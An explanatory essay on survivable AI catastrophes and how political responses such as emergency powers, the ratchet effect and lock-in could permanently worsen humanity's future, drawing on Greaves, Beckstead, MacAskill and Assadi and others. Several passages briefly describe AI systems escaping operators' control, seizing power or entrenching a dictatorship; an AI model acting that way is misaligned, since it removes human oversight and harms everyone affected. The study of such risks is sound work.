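# Survivable AI catastrophes that permanently change civilization's course

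## What a survivable catastrophe and a permanent shift are

A survivable catastrophe is a disaster that does great harm but leaves enough people, knowledge and institutions to rebuild. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A disaster that people survive and repair could still leave the world permanently worse because of how governments, companies and the public respond. Some researchers worry about this possibility with artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the worry is sound depends a good deal on how "recovery" and "permanent" are defined.

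Suppose attackers use AI systems to break into the electricity network of a country with roughly the population and power consumption of the United States. The power stays off for three weeks. About 40,000 people die in hospitals whose generators fail, in unheated homes, and from unsafe water. Engineers shut down the AI systems and, within a year, repair the grid. Nothing like this has happened, and the example leaves open who the attackers were.

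Direct damage is the death and destruction that the disaster itself causes, which here means the 40,000 dead, the ruined equipment and the lost output. Response damage is the harm that governments, companies and the public do in reaction to the disaster. The country's parliament might grant the government emergency powers (legal authority to act outside normal limits while a declared emergency lasts), and the government might still hold half of them ten years later. Historians and economists use the term ratchet effect for this pattern, in which state power grows in a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. The country might also blame a rival state on thin evidence. That would be a failure of attribution, which covers both the finding of who or what caused an incident and how far others believe that finding. The death toll would not include any of this harm. The response might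 also not be harmful, since the attack could serve as a warning shot, an alarming event that moves people to prevent a worse one.

The line between the two sorts of damage is blurry. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) counts deaths from COVID-19 as part of the pandemic itself and its educational, economic and cultural consequences as after-effects. These after-effects arguably also matter when judging how large the catastrophe was. Some came from the virus and some from people's response to it. In the grid disaster, deaths from a slow relief effort would be just as hard to assign. This matters little for the question of permanence, because those deaths stop when the power returns and only continuing harm is at issue.

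### Permanent loss, with and without extinction

An existential catastrophe does not require extinction. Greaves gives three examples in which people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces humanity to subsistence, with advanced civilization never re-emerging; an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently; and climate change so extreme that the Earth can never again support as many people. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine another, in which an AI takes all power from humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as humans conserve giant pandas.

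Extinction is not sufficient for a catastrophe either. Greaves argues that *Homo sapiens* could disappear without the loss of anything important, if it evolved into another species or gave way to successors with the same capacity for thought and feeling. Humanity will also die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe.

Greaves suggests that a catastrophe is existential if humanity permanently loses "a large fraction" of the expected value of its future, meaning the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probability. She thinks either 90 or 50 percent would be a reasonable threshold, so a permanent loss of 5 percent would not count. It would still be a trajectory change, a wider term for any lasting difference in how good or bad the future is, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The term covers every existential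 catastrophe, as well as modest changes and changes for the better. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued since 2013 for paying attention to the whole class.

Survivable and existential catastrophes can overlap. A disaster is survivable if it leaves people able to recover, even if they never do. A society with every means of rebuilding could build something much worse, and the disaster would then have been both survivable and the start of an existential catastrophe.

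Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become extremely hard to reverse. MacAskill and Assadi define it more strictly, as a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they include earlier states that would tend to lead to one. They judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, though they did not calculate this.

People living through a permanent catastrophe may not know that it is permanent. Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance forms in the reasonable hope of overthrowing it within a lifetime. But the rulers have an AI technology that makes them impossible to overthrow, and only their inner circle knows. The catastrophe happened at the takeover, yet everyone else has no evidence that it is permanent and may never get any. Conversely,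 a regime that looks immovable may fall within a decade. Historical evidence can show how long a change has lasted but not that it will last forever, so claims about lock-in are always claims about probability.

### What recovers, and along which path

The claim that a society "recovered" is ambiguous, because its population, economy, institutions and values do not have to recover together.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) give the fullest treatment of the material side in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They consider disasters far worse than the grid attack, after which survivors might lose industry, or agriculture as well. They expect agriculture to return in most cases, since survivors would remember that it works and could still find productive crops. They are less confident about industry, which arose independently only once, in Britain, after several advanced agricultural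 civilizations had failed to develop it. The cheapest fossil fuels are also gone. But ruined cities would hold plenty of refined metal, and wind and water power would remain. Baum and colleagues think survivors would be about as likely to regain a lost industrial base as never to regain it. They present these judgments as tentative, and nobody has the data to do much better.

They also remark that survivors might reject industry because they see it as the cause of the catastrophe, a possibility that matters well beyond such extreme cases. A change in values would then hold the economy back even though the population had recovered and the materials were available. After the grid disaster, it is more likely that the economy would recover but political institutions and values would not. The dead amount to about one in 8,000 of the population, and the economy has its electricity back, but a court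 that lost the power to review surveillance orders in the second week may not have regained it. Twenty years later, adults who have never lived without those orders may not think that anything has been lost.

Baum and colleagues sort civilization's possible long-term paths into four types:

- **Status quo:** civilization continues in broadly its present state.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it significant harm.
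- **Technological transformation:** radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
- **Astronomical:** it expands beyond the Earth.

A single future can belong to more than one type, as when a new technology causes a catastrophe. The status quo probably can't last. Even if nothing else ends it, the warming Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years.

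The grid disaster's direct damage matters little in this scheme, because it would be a temporary setback on a status quo path, visible in the country's statistics for a few years. The disaster could matter more only if the response to it changed which path comes next, for instance by changing who develops advanced AI, how fast and under what rules.

### Severity and persistence

A second classification deals with AI disasters in particular. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rank such events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, their report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only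 12 of them concrete enough for their cost to be estimated.

| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain; below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, containable but perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | 4 |

The lower boundary is adapted from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to mark a national-level event. In one of the eight bounded scenarios, which is close to the invented disaster, AI systems managing energy supplies cause longer and longer blackouts in the United States and Europe. Stix and colleagues assume that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand goes unmet for three months, price each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, and estimate a cost of about $2.26 trillion. At the same prices,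 three weeks without any power in a country that uses as much electricity as the United States would cost $2.2 trillion to $3.3 trillion. This estimate is very rough because the prices come from outages of 8 to 16 hours, but it puts the invented disaster well inside the bounded range.

The example belongs there only by analogy, since the attackers may have got exactly what they wanted from their AI systems, in which case nobody lost control of anything. The larger problem is how Stix and colleagues define "persistence". They compare an event to a row of falling dominoes. It stops persisting when someone halts the cascade, whether or not anyone stands the fallen dominoes up again. By that measure the grid disaster was over once engineers had shut the systems down and restored the power. A surveillance law still in force fifty years later would not raise its score. They also used economic cost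 to measure both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot identify an event that cost little at the time but had lasting effects. They exclude the gradual disempowerment of humanity. The classification is useful for emergency planners, who need to know how hard an AI system will be to stop, but it does not measure permanence in the sense needed here.

### Why smaller permanent losses might matter

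If only existential catastrophes mattered in the long run, most response damage would be a side issue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb close to this, which he calls Maxipok: people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue against it. They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with 0 marking the situation without the action and 1 the situation with it. Then, counting a catastrophe as worth nothing:

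gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if civilization survives. Their example is a world facing a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 percent worse at every later date. If the future is otherwise worth 100, creating the government adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 5 from the second, but it is still the right choice under Maxipok.

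Bostrom's rule would still be safe if nearly all futures were either very good or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing this. First, any decent civilization may eventually become the best one, though a single immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Second, there may be a low limit on how good a future can be, which most surviving societies would reach. But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad a future can be, so futures could still differ enormously on the negative side. Third, the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that all other uses are worth almost nothing by comparison. They are agnostic about this third reason, and they point out that groups with different aims may divide the resources among themselves, which would put the total value anywhere between the extremes.

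The best reply probably comes from a reader of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader suggested that most of the things that could become locked in and move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and Bostrom's rule would already cover them. Other sceptics hold that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could make a temporary ruler permanent.

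The dispute affects how much we should worry about a disaster like the one on the grid. Suppose the response to it had a 1 percent chance of making the whole future 5 percent worse. The expected loss would be 0.05 percent of the future's value, about as bad as adding a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction. That is half of MacAskill and Assadi's 0.1 percent threshold for a "grand challenge". The forum reader thinks that moderate permanent losses like this are rare, and that we should look for a small chance of a very large one.

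### Three hard cases

A disaster that delays progress by a century can leave no lasting trace only if civilization's growth has a fixed size limit. Baum and colleagues compare a civilization that grows exponentially with an identical one that starts later. If there is a size limit, both eventually reach it and the gap closes. If growth never stops, or stops at a fixed date, the gap stays open. With a doubling every 25 years, a century's delay leaves the later civilization at one-sixteenth of the size it would otherwise have had. A delay that leaves no trace is not a trajectory change. It still takes a century out of history's total welfare, but over a billion years that is one part in ten million.

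*A disaster changes who governs, but not how well.* Suppose the blackout brings down one party and permanently installs another that is equally competent and decent. This is lock-in without trajectory change, because the future is different but no worse. But judging how well the new party governs has to include all its later decisions. If the new rulers govern as well today but are harder to remove when they make mistakes, the expected value of the future has already fallen, even though nobody can yet point to a bad decision.

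*A disaster hastens a change already under way.* Suppose the surveillance law was in draft before the attack and parliament would have passed it five years later anyway. A trajectory change is a difference from what would have happened otherwise, so the attack accounts for only five years of the law, even if the law lasts for centuries. The attack could have a longer effect if something irreversible happens during those five years. MacAskill and Assadi list hastening or postponing irreversible decisions as one way to change how people make them. For example, the country might settle the permanent rules for its most powerful AI systems during that time, with the surveillance law already in force.

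## The argument that the response can do the lasting harm

The worry about what might follow a disaster like the grid attack rests on five premises:

1. Survivable disasters are more likely than unrecoverable ones.
2. A survivable disaster provokes large political changes.
3. Some of these changes are harmful.
4. Some of the harmful changes last.
5. The lasting ones would not have happened anyway.

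If all five are true, some of the long-term danger from AI comes from disasters that humanity would survive. The size of that share depends on how often each step happens and how much is lost at the end.

The claim about likelihood is the easiest to support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimates were 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. But an accident that killed 50 people would probably not change how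 a country is governed. Premise 1 has to be true of disasters large enough to do that, and neither forecast is specific to those disasters.

People probably have to see a disaster as an attack or as a sign of worse to come before it leads to large political changes. A high death toll alone is not enough. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, about as many as the hypothetical blackout, but provoke no emergency laws.

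Premise 3 is almost certainly true as stated, since any large package of new laws will contain some bad ones. But a disaster's political effects are harmful on balance only if the bad changes outweigh the good ones, which is a much stronger claim.

The claim that a change lasts is in some tension with the claim that it would not have happened anyway. A change that fits where a country was already heading is likely to last, but it would probably have come without the disaster. If the surveillance law had little support before the attack, parliament passed it because of the attack, but a later parliament has more reason to repeal it. The argument works best for changes that only a disaster makes possible and that then become hard to undo, perhaps because the people who gained power can use it to protect themselves.

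### Beckstead's case for taking lesser catastrophes seriously

Beckstead developed much of this argument in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He wrote it to explain why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, worked on catastrophes that would not kill everyone. He defined a level 1 event as a continuous chain of events in which hundreds of millions of people die, and a level 2 event as one in which humanity goes extinct. People with a "level 2 focus" think that anyone who wants to protect humanity's long-term potential should work almost exclusively on preventing extinction. People with a "dual focus" think that level 1 events threaten that potential comparably, and want to prevent both kinds of event.

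The case for focusing on level 2 events is that humanity is hard to wipe out. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that a nuclear war or an engineered virus could leave enough survivors in stocked bunkers to preserve the species. But a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors. If civilization always recovers fully from anything short of extinction, the harm from a level 1 event is temporary, however terrible.

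Beckstead thought that full recovery was much more likely than not, but he saw little reason to be confident. The scientific, technological and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and scholars disagree about what caused it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that without an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, no country would ever have developed computers or antibiotics. The historian David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialization were bound to appear eventually. Humanity also has almost no experience of shocks on this scale. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the world's people. The Black Death killed 17 to 45 percent, but it struck before the rapid progress began and so could not have interrupted it.

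He compared humanity to someone who is trying to raise a sapling into a great redwood but has no idea how saplings work. Even if the sapling survives losing 40 percent of its branches, its owner cannot be sure it will still reach its full height.

Some of the mechanisms Beckstead proposed involve science. Research depends on skills that scientists pass on in person, and only a few places do it best. If a catastrophe hit those places, science might stall for decades or never return to its old pace. During a long stall, another catastrophe could drive humanity extinct, or people could use up the fossil fuels before finding a replacement. Other mechanisms are political and moral. Power could move from open societies to authoritarian ones, a culture hostile to tolerance and equality could spread across the world, or wars between states could become common again, with much more destructive weapons.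 People could also make irreversible mistakes with new technology. He thought, for example, that a superintelligent AI was more likely to have the wrong values if less careful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

Only the political and moral mechanisms apply to disasters like the grid attack. A level 1 event kills thousands of times as many people. Losing 40,000 people in one country would not end a scientific tradition, but it could still bring an authoritarian government to power or start an arms race. Much of Beckstead's uncertainty about recovery is uncertainty about direct damage, so his argument gives less support to worrying about smaller disasters than it might seem to.

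He also considered three ways in which a catastrophe might help:

- **It could be a warning shot.** He thought that people would mostly learn to prepare for the same kind of disaster.
- **Modern civilization may do more harm than good**, for example to animals and the environment, in which case disrupting it would be an improvement. Beckstead thought that progress was clearly good on balance and that there were much cheaper ways to fix its problems.
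- **Technology might be set back further than wisdom**, so that humanity would be more mature when it reached advanced AI. He replied that people can do little useful preparation decades before a technology arrives, whereas good people and institutions are valuable whatever happens.

He admitted that his overall judgment, that these benefits do not outweigh the harms, would be hard to justify formally.

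Beckstead concluded that, for most risks, level 1 and level 2 events threaten the long-term future about equally, because level 1 events are much more likely. He allowed a possible exception for advanced AI, where extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts from a 2022 tournament that lend this exception some support. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100, counting a fall in population to below 5,000 as "extinction".

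| Cause and forecasters | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens (superforecasters) | 1.8% | 0.012% | 150 |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 4 |

On these figures, a dual focus is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear weapons or pandemics. Including smaller AI disasters would greatly raise the ratio, but each would presumably be less likely to change the long-term future.

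In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman agreed with its main argument but distinguished the total risk from the good that extra work can do. He argued that if institutions give extinction no more priority than lesser catastrophes, there may be neglected opportunities to prevent it. His example was nuclear winter, an extreme risk with almost no scientific literature. Beckstead replied that extinction and lesser catastrophes were about equally neglected in most fields, including AI, where both loss of control and the use of AI for oppression received very little attention. Shulman accepted most of this.

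Shulman also pointed out that an AI catastrophe is much more likely to end humanity than to end technological civilization, since the AI systems could carry on. The long-term loss would then come from an AI civilization that was much less valuable than the alternative, or that failed to survive as well. This makes the death toll an even poorer guide to the long-term loss.

Jim Terry suggested, in a comment that another reader reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a level 1 event might immediately provoke a level 2 event. Beckstead had not discussed this possibility. In Terry's example, one catastrophic use of biological weapons leads another country to build a military AI for its own defense, and this reaction does more harm than the original disaster. Terry thought this kind of sequence was moderately likely.

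### Several harms at once

AI could also cause a catastrophe without any single large shock. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues only that three claims are each plausible enough to deserve study. The first is that AI will cause several different harms, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, accidents, unemployment, wider access to biological weapons, and concentration of wealth and power. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. The third is that the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that power is still divided among many people and institutions at the outset, that humans can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions.

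In the main interaction he describes, some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could turn people against the existing order and cause chronic unrest. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. The rich could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to act. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what is going wrong.

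Bales sees three routes from there to a permanent loss. A small group could gain extreme power and keep it with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Competition could push companies and governments to hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as GDP, until people can no longer take back control. AI systems could also seize power, which would be easier if people had already given them a lot of it.

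In Bales's model, governments do too little because they no longer have the capacity, whereas the main fear after a single shock is that they will do too much. But he notes that AI might first weaken states and so open the way to authoritarian coups that make them strong again. After the blackout, parliament could review its emergency laws once the power returned, but a polycrisis has no clear end, so the time for a review might never come. In a polycrisis, an event like the blackout would matter mainly for the capacity it used up. A government already dealing with mass unemployment and a bioweapon scare might not cope with three weeks without electricity, even if it could have managed any one of these alone.

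Bales deliberately leaves out interactions that reduce harm, though he mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation of AI. He gives no probability for the whole sequence.

### What the argument implies in numbers

For a single shock, the expected long-term loss is:

expected loss = p × (q₋d₋ − q₊d₊)

Here p is the chance of the disaster. The chance that the disaster, if it happens, causes a lasting change for the worse is q₋, and d₋ is the share of the future's value that this change would remove. Similarly, q₊ and d₊ are the chance and size of a lasting change for the better. In Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a curve shows how well humanity is doing at each moment, and the value of a change is the area between the original curve and the altered one. In this picture, d is that area as a share of the total. Premise 1 is about p. The other four premises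 are part of q₋, which counts a change only if the disaster causes it, it is harmful, it lasts, and it would not have happened anyway.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance this century of an AI disaster that dominates a major country's politics for years. Such a disaster has a 5 percent chance of causing a lasting change that costs 10 percent of the future's value, and a 10 percent chance of causing one that adds 2 percent. Then:

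0.40 × (0.05 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.02) = 0.0012

The expected loss is 0.12 percent of the future's value, just above MacAskill and Assadi's threshold for a grand challenge. The expected loss from a 1 percent risk of extinction would be about eight times as large.

If q₋ were only 2 percent, the good and bad changes would cancel out. Below that, the disaster would improve the long-term future on average, though it would still have killed a great many people. To be as bad as a direct extinction risk of size x, the disaster needs a much higher value:

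q₋ = (x/p + q₊d₊) / d₋

If x is 1 percent, q₋ would have to be 27 percent. The table shows the same calculation with the tournament's two median forecasts of extinction from AI, and with a much larger loss.

| Direct extinction risk (x) | Break-even q₋ if the bad change costs 10% | Break-even q₋ if it costs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| 1% (illustrative) | 27% | 5.4% |
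| 3% (AI experts) | 77% | 15.4% |

To rival extinction, a moderate change has to be a fairly likely result of the disaster, while a severe one can be quite unlikely. This supports the advice of the reader of *Against Maxipok* to look for small chances of very large losses. Such a loss could also come from later danger. If an arms race after the disaster added 10 percentage points to the chance of extinction, d₋ would be about 10 percent.

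Few researchers have tried to estimate the product q₋d₋. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated something close to it for disasters that reduce the food supply. It used a survey sent to 32 researchers on global catastrophes. About eight replied, two of whom had co-written the paper. On average, respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 42 percent, whereas the loss was 7 percent in a version of the paper's model that used Anders Sandberg's inputs. For a 10 percent shortfall in world food production, the figures were 13 percent and 0.03 percent.

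The two estimates differ by a factor of 6 for the nuclear war and by a factor of more than 400 for the food shortfall. The grid attack is smaller than either disaster, so there is even less evidence about its long-term effect. If Sandberg is right, long-term damage falls much faster than the size of the disaster, and most survivable disasters hardly matter in the long run. The estimates also include direct damage, so they don't measure the effect of the response alone. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is even more sceptical. Its author would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to an AI lock-in this century were below one in 100 million.

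### Objections

Civilization has recovered from plague and two world wars, which is evidence against premise 4, that some of the harm lasts. Colin Rust, another commenter on Beckstead's post, noted that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped its survivors in western Europe. Wages rose, serfdom declined, and labor-saving inventions became more attractive. Beckstead replied that this is weak evidence about what a similar catastrophe would do to a civilization in the middle of rapid progress. Rust also gave an example of lasting harm. He recalled that by some measures world trade did not return to its pre-First World War level until the 1990s, and he thought the war had arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War.

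*Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues, 2013) tests this more carefully with economic data. It compares each country that suffered a large natural disaster with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries used to estimate how that country would have fared without the disaster. Only extremely large disasters reduced output in the long run. Ten years later, income per person was roughly 30 percentage points below what it would otherwise have been, according to PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website. But the result was statistically significant only for Iran and Nicaragua, where radical political revolutions followed the disasters. Once the paper controlled for the revolutions, even the largest disasters had no significant effect on growth.

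This finding gives the argument some support, because economies usually absorb the direct damage and the lasting losses appeared where politics changed. But there were only two such cases, and revolutions have many causes, so the disasters may have had little to do with these two.

There is also evidence that "absorbed" damage can be hard to see. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* uses data on 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008 to compare countries' growth before and after they were exposed. A cyclone event more severe than 90 percent of the others lowers income per person by an estimated 7.4 percent two decades later. A casual observer would miss this loss because it builds up through slightly slower growth over fifteen years.

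A deeper challenge to premise 4 is that a change that lasts for a century may still wash out over longer periods. If a surveillance regime has an even chance of ending in each century, its chance of surviving for a thousand years is about one in a thousand. Extinction does not fade in this way. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot justifiably believe that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now.

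MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of a dictator who secures power for ten years and uses them to gain another twenty, during which the regime obtains artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and entrenches itself indefinitely. The paper also argues that anyone who thinks the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade should care only about whether some civilization descended from humanity survives. An AI takeover would then not count as a disaster, since the AI's civilization would be descended from humanity. The dictator example depends heavily on timing. A ten-year emergency is much more dangerous if people make irreversible decisions about AI during it than if those decisions are centuries away.

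Another objection is that nobody knows whether the lasting effects would be good or bad. This is compatible with premise 3 but undermines the stronger claim that the harmful changes outweigh the good ones. Schwitzgebel makes the strongest version of the objection, arguing that we cannot justifiably think that even nuclear war is more likely to have bad than good consequences over a billion years. Sören Mindermann made a more modest version in reply to Beckstead, suggesting that a disaster caused by poor coordination might teach countries to coordinate, and that a delay to dangerous technology might give institutions time to improve. Beckstead answered that many devastating wars had involved coordination failures without preparing anyone to deal with climate change, and that a catastrophe might slow social progress as much as technology.

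In the illustrative figures, lowering q₋ from 5 percent to 1 percent is enough to turn an expected loss of 0.12 percent into an expected gain of 0.04 percent. However, a government can act sensibly after a disaster without knowing whether the disaster's overall effect will be good or bad. If it can tell that an emergency law without an end date is more dangerous than one that expires after a year, it can reduce q₋ by choosing the one that expires.

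Premise 5 is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun history without the disaster. Economists can estimate what would have happened in one country by looking at others that escaped, but a change that affects the whole world leaves no such comparison. Existing political trends make the problem worse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Eight are now democracies, and the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of them would be authoritarian by then if AI progress is rapid. The question did not assume a disaster. If one of those countries became authoritarian after an AI disaster, it would be hard to show that the disaster was the cause.

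An effect that is hard to measure can still be large, and sometimes there is useful evidence of what would have happened anyway, such as whether a law was already in draft or how legislators had voted on it before. But doubts about whether the response caused the harmful changes should lower q₋. If half of the lasting harmful changes would have come anyway, q₋ falls from 5 to 2.5 percent in the example. Unless the good changes would also have come anyway, the expected loss falls by five-sixths, to 0.02 percent of the future's value.

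## Emergency powers after a disaster

Emergency powers are the best-studied way that disasters lead to lasting political change. Governments declare emergencies often and in public, so researchers can compare what happened afterwards in dozens of countries.

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, report that nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016. At the end of the Second World War the share was only about 70 percent, according to Voigt's *Contracting for Catastrophe*. The rules have to settle six matters:

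| Matter | What the rules settle | In the grid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events count as an emergency | Whether sabotage by AI counts, or only floods, epidemics and invasions |
| Declaration | Who can declare one, and who must agree | The prime minister alone, or only with parliament |
| Scope | Which powers the government gains | Seizing private generators, searching computers without a warrant, censoring news |
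| Renewal | How long the emergency lasts, and who can extend it | Thirty days, with or without a vote for thirty more |
| Review | Who can examine the government's orders | Whether the courts keep their power over surveillance orders |
| End | Who can stop the emergency, and what happens to the orders | Whether the searches stop when the power returns |

Lawmakers usually take more care over how an emergency starts than over how it ends. Johnson (2026), in *Permanent Emergency*, calls this an "exit problem" and gives France and Israel as examples. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French president declared a 12-day state of emergency, which was renewed for two years. Just before it expired in 2017, parliament wrote several of its measures into permanent law, including warrantless restrictions on movement and the forced closure of places of worship. Israel has had a state of emergency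 since its founding in 1948, and its parliament regularly extends it. Other governments break the rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful.

In the United States, a president can extend a national emergency without Congress's approval. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency that allowed him to call up military reservists. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Bush and his successors have renewed this one more than twenty times. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 it voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican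 border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

However, an emergency's length is a poor measure of its harm. The 2001 emergency mostly concerns military personnel, and the surveillance laws that followed the attacks have a separate legal basis. France's emergency lasted less than a tenth as long but probably affected ordinary residents more.

### The ratchet effect and its critics

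The best-known account of the ratchet effect is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of the US government by the economic historian Robert Higgs. Higgs divided a crisis into five stages. Before the crisis, government grows along its normal path. It then expands sharply, reaches a peak, and shrinks as the danger passes. In the last stage normal life resumes, but government is larger than it would have been without the crisis.

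Suppose the country in the grid disaster employed 1,000 people to monitor its computer networks before the attack, and would have employed 1,200 ten years later without it. It hires 10,000 during the emergency and later dismisses most of them, but 3,000 remain after ten years. The ratchet effect is the difference between 3,000 and 1,200, or 1,800 people. Higgs thought that governments stop cutting back early because people who benefit from the new agencies defend them, courts have accepted new precedents, and the public has got used to a more active state.

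Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, calls this expansion the "stomp reflex". *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, summarizes his argument that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis. Unlike the ratchet, which concerns what an emergency leaves behind, Kemp's term describes how one begins.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticize both ideas in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). According to the panic theory, frightened people accept harsh measures they would reject if calm. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also make people attend to a danger they had neglected, and that governments make mistakes in calm times too, by doing too little. They object to the ratchet theory because nobody has explained why changes should stick only when they restrict liberty. The theory also seems to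 fit history badly. If every crisis had left new restrictions behind, Americans should have fewer civil liberties today than two centuries ago, but they have many more.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Higgs was mainly concerned with the size of government and its control of the economy, and a state can tax and regulate more while jailing fewer dissidents. The long-run growth of civil liberties doesn't refute the ratchet either. Higgs defined the ratchet by comparison with what would have happened without the crises, and civil liberties might have grown even faster without them.

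Another legal scholar, Mark Tushnet, argued in *Defending Korematsu?* (2003) that societies learn from past overreach. During the Second World War the US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, and in 1988 Congress apologized. After the September 11 attacks the government did not intern Muslim Americans in the same way. But societies may learn only to avoid the specific measure they regret, and after 2001 the government turned to surveillance instead. Societies would have almost no history to learn from for some responses to an AI disaster, such as cutting off a model that millions of people use.

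### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

The most direct evidence comes from Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent, so the size of the effect depends on the details of the analysis. Their summary of that version for the political science website Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), draws on expert ratings that show 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Where a significant decline coincided with an emergency, 86 percent of the democracies eventually collapsed.

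A relative increase in risk can sound larger than the absolute increase. If, for illustration, a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in any given year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5 percent, and a two-year emergency would add about 3 percentage points in total. Erosion in one country is also far from a permanent loss for humanity, unless that country is one that decides how the world develops AI.

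It is hard to tell whether emergencies cause the decline, because a leader who wants to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared one that allowed him to rule by decree. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Turkish democracy was already declining before the coup attempt. The emergency made the purge faster and gave it legal cover, but Erdoğan might have reached much the same point more slowly without it. The first version of Lührmann and Rooney's paper compared an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse, and their estimate does not separate these two roles.

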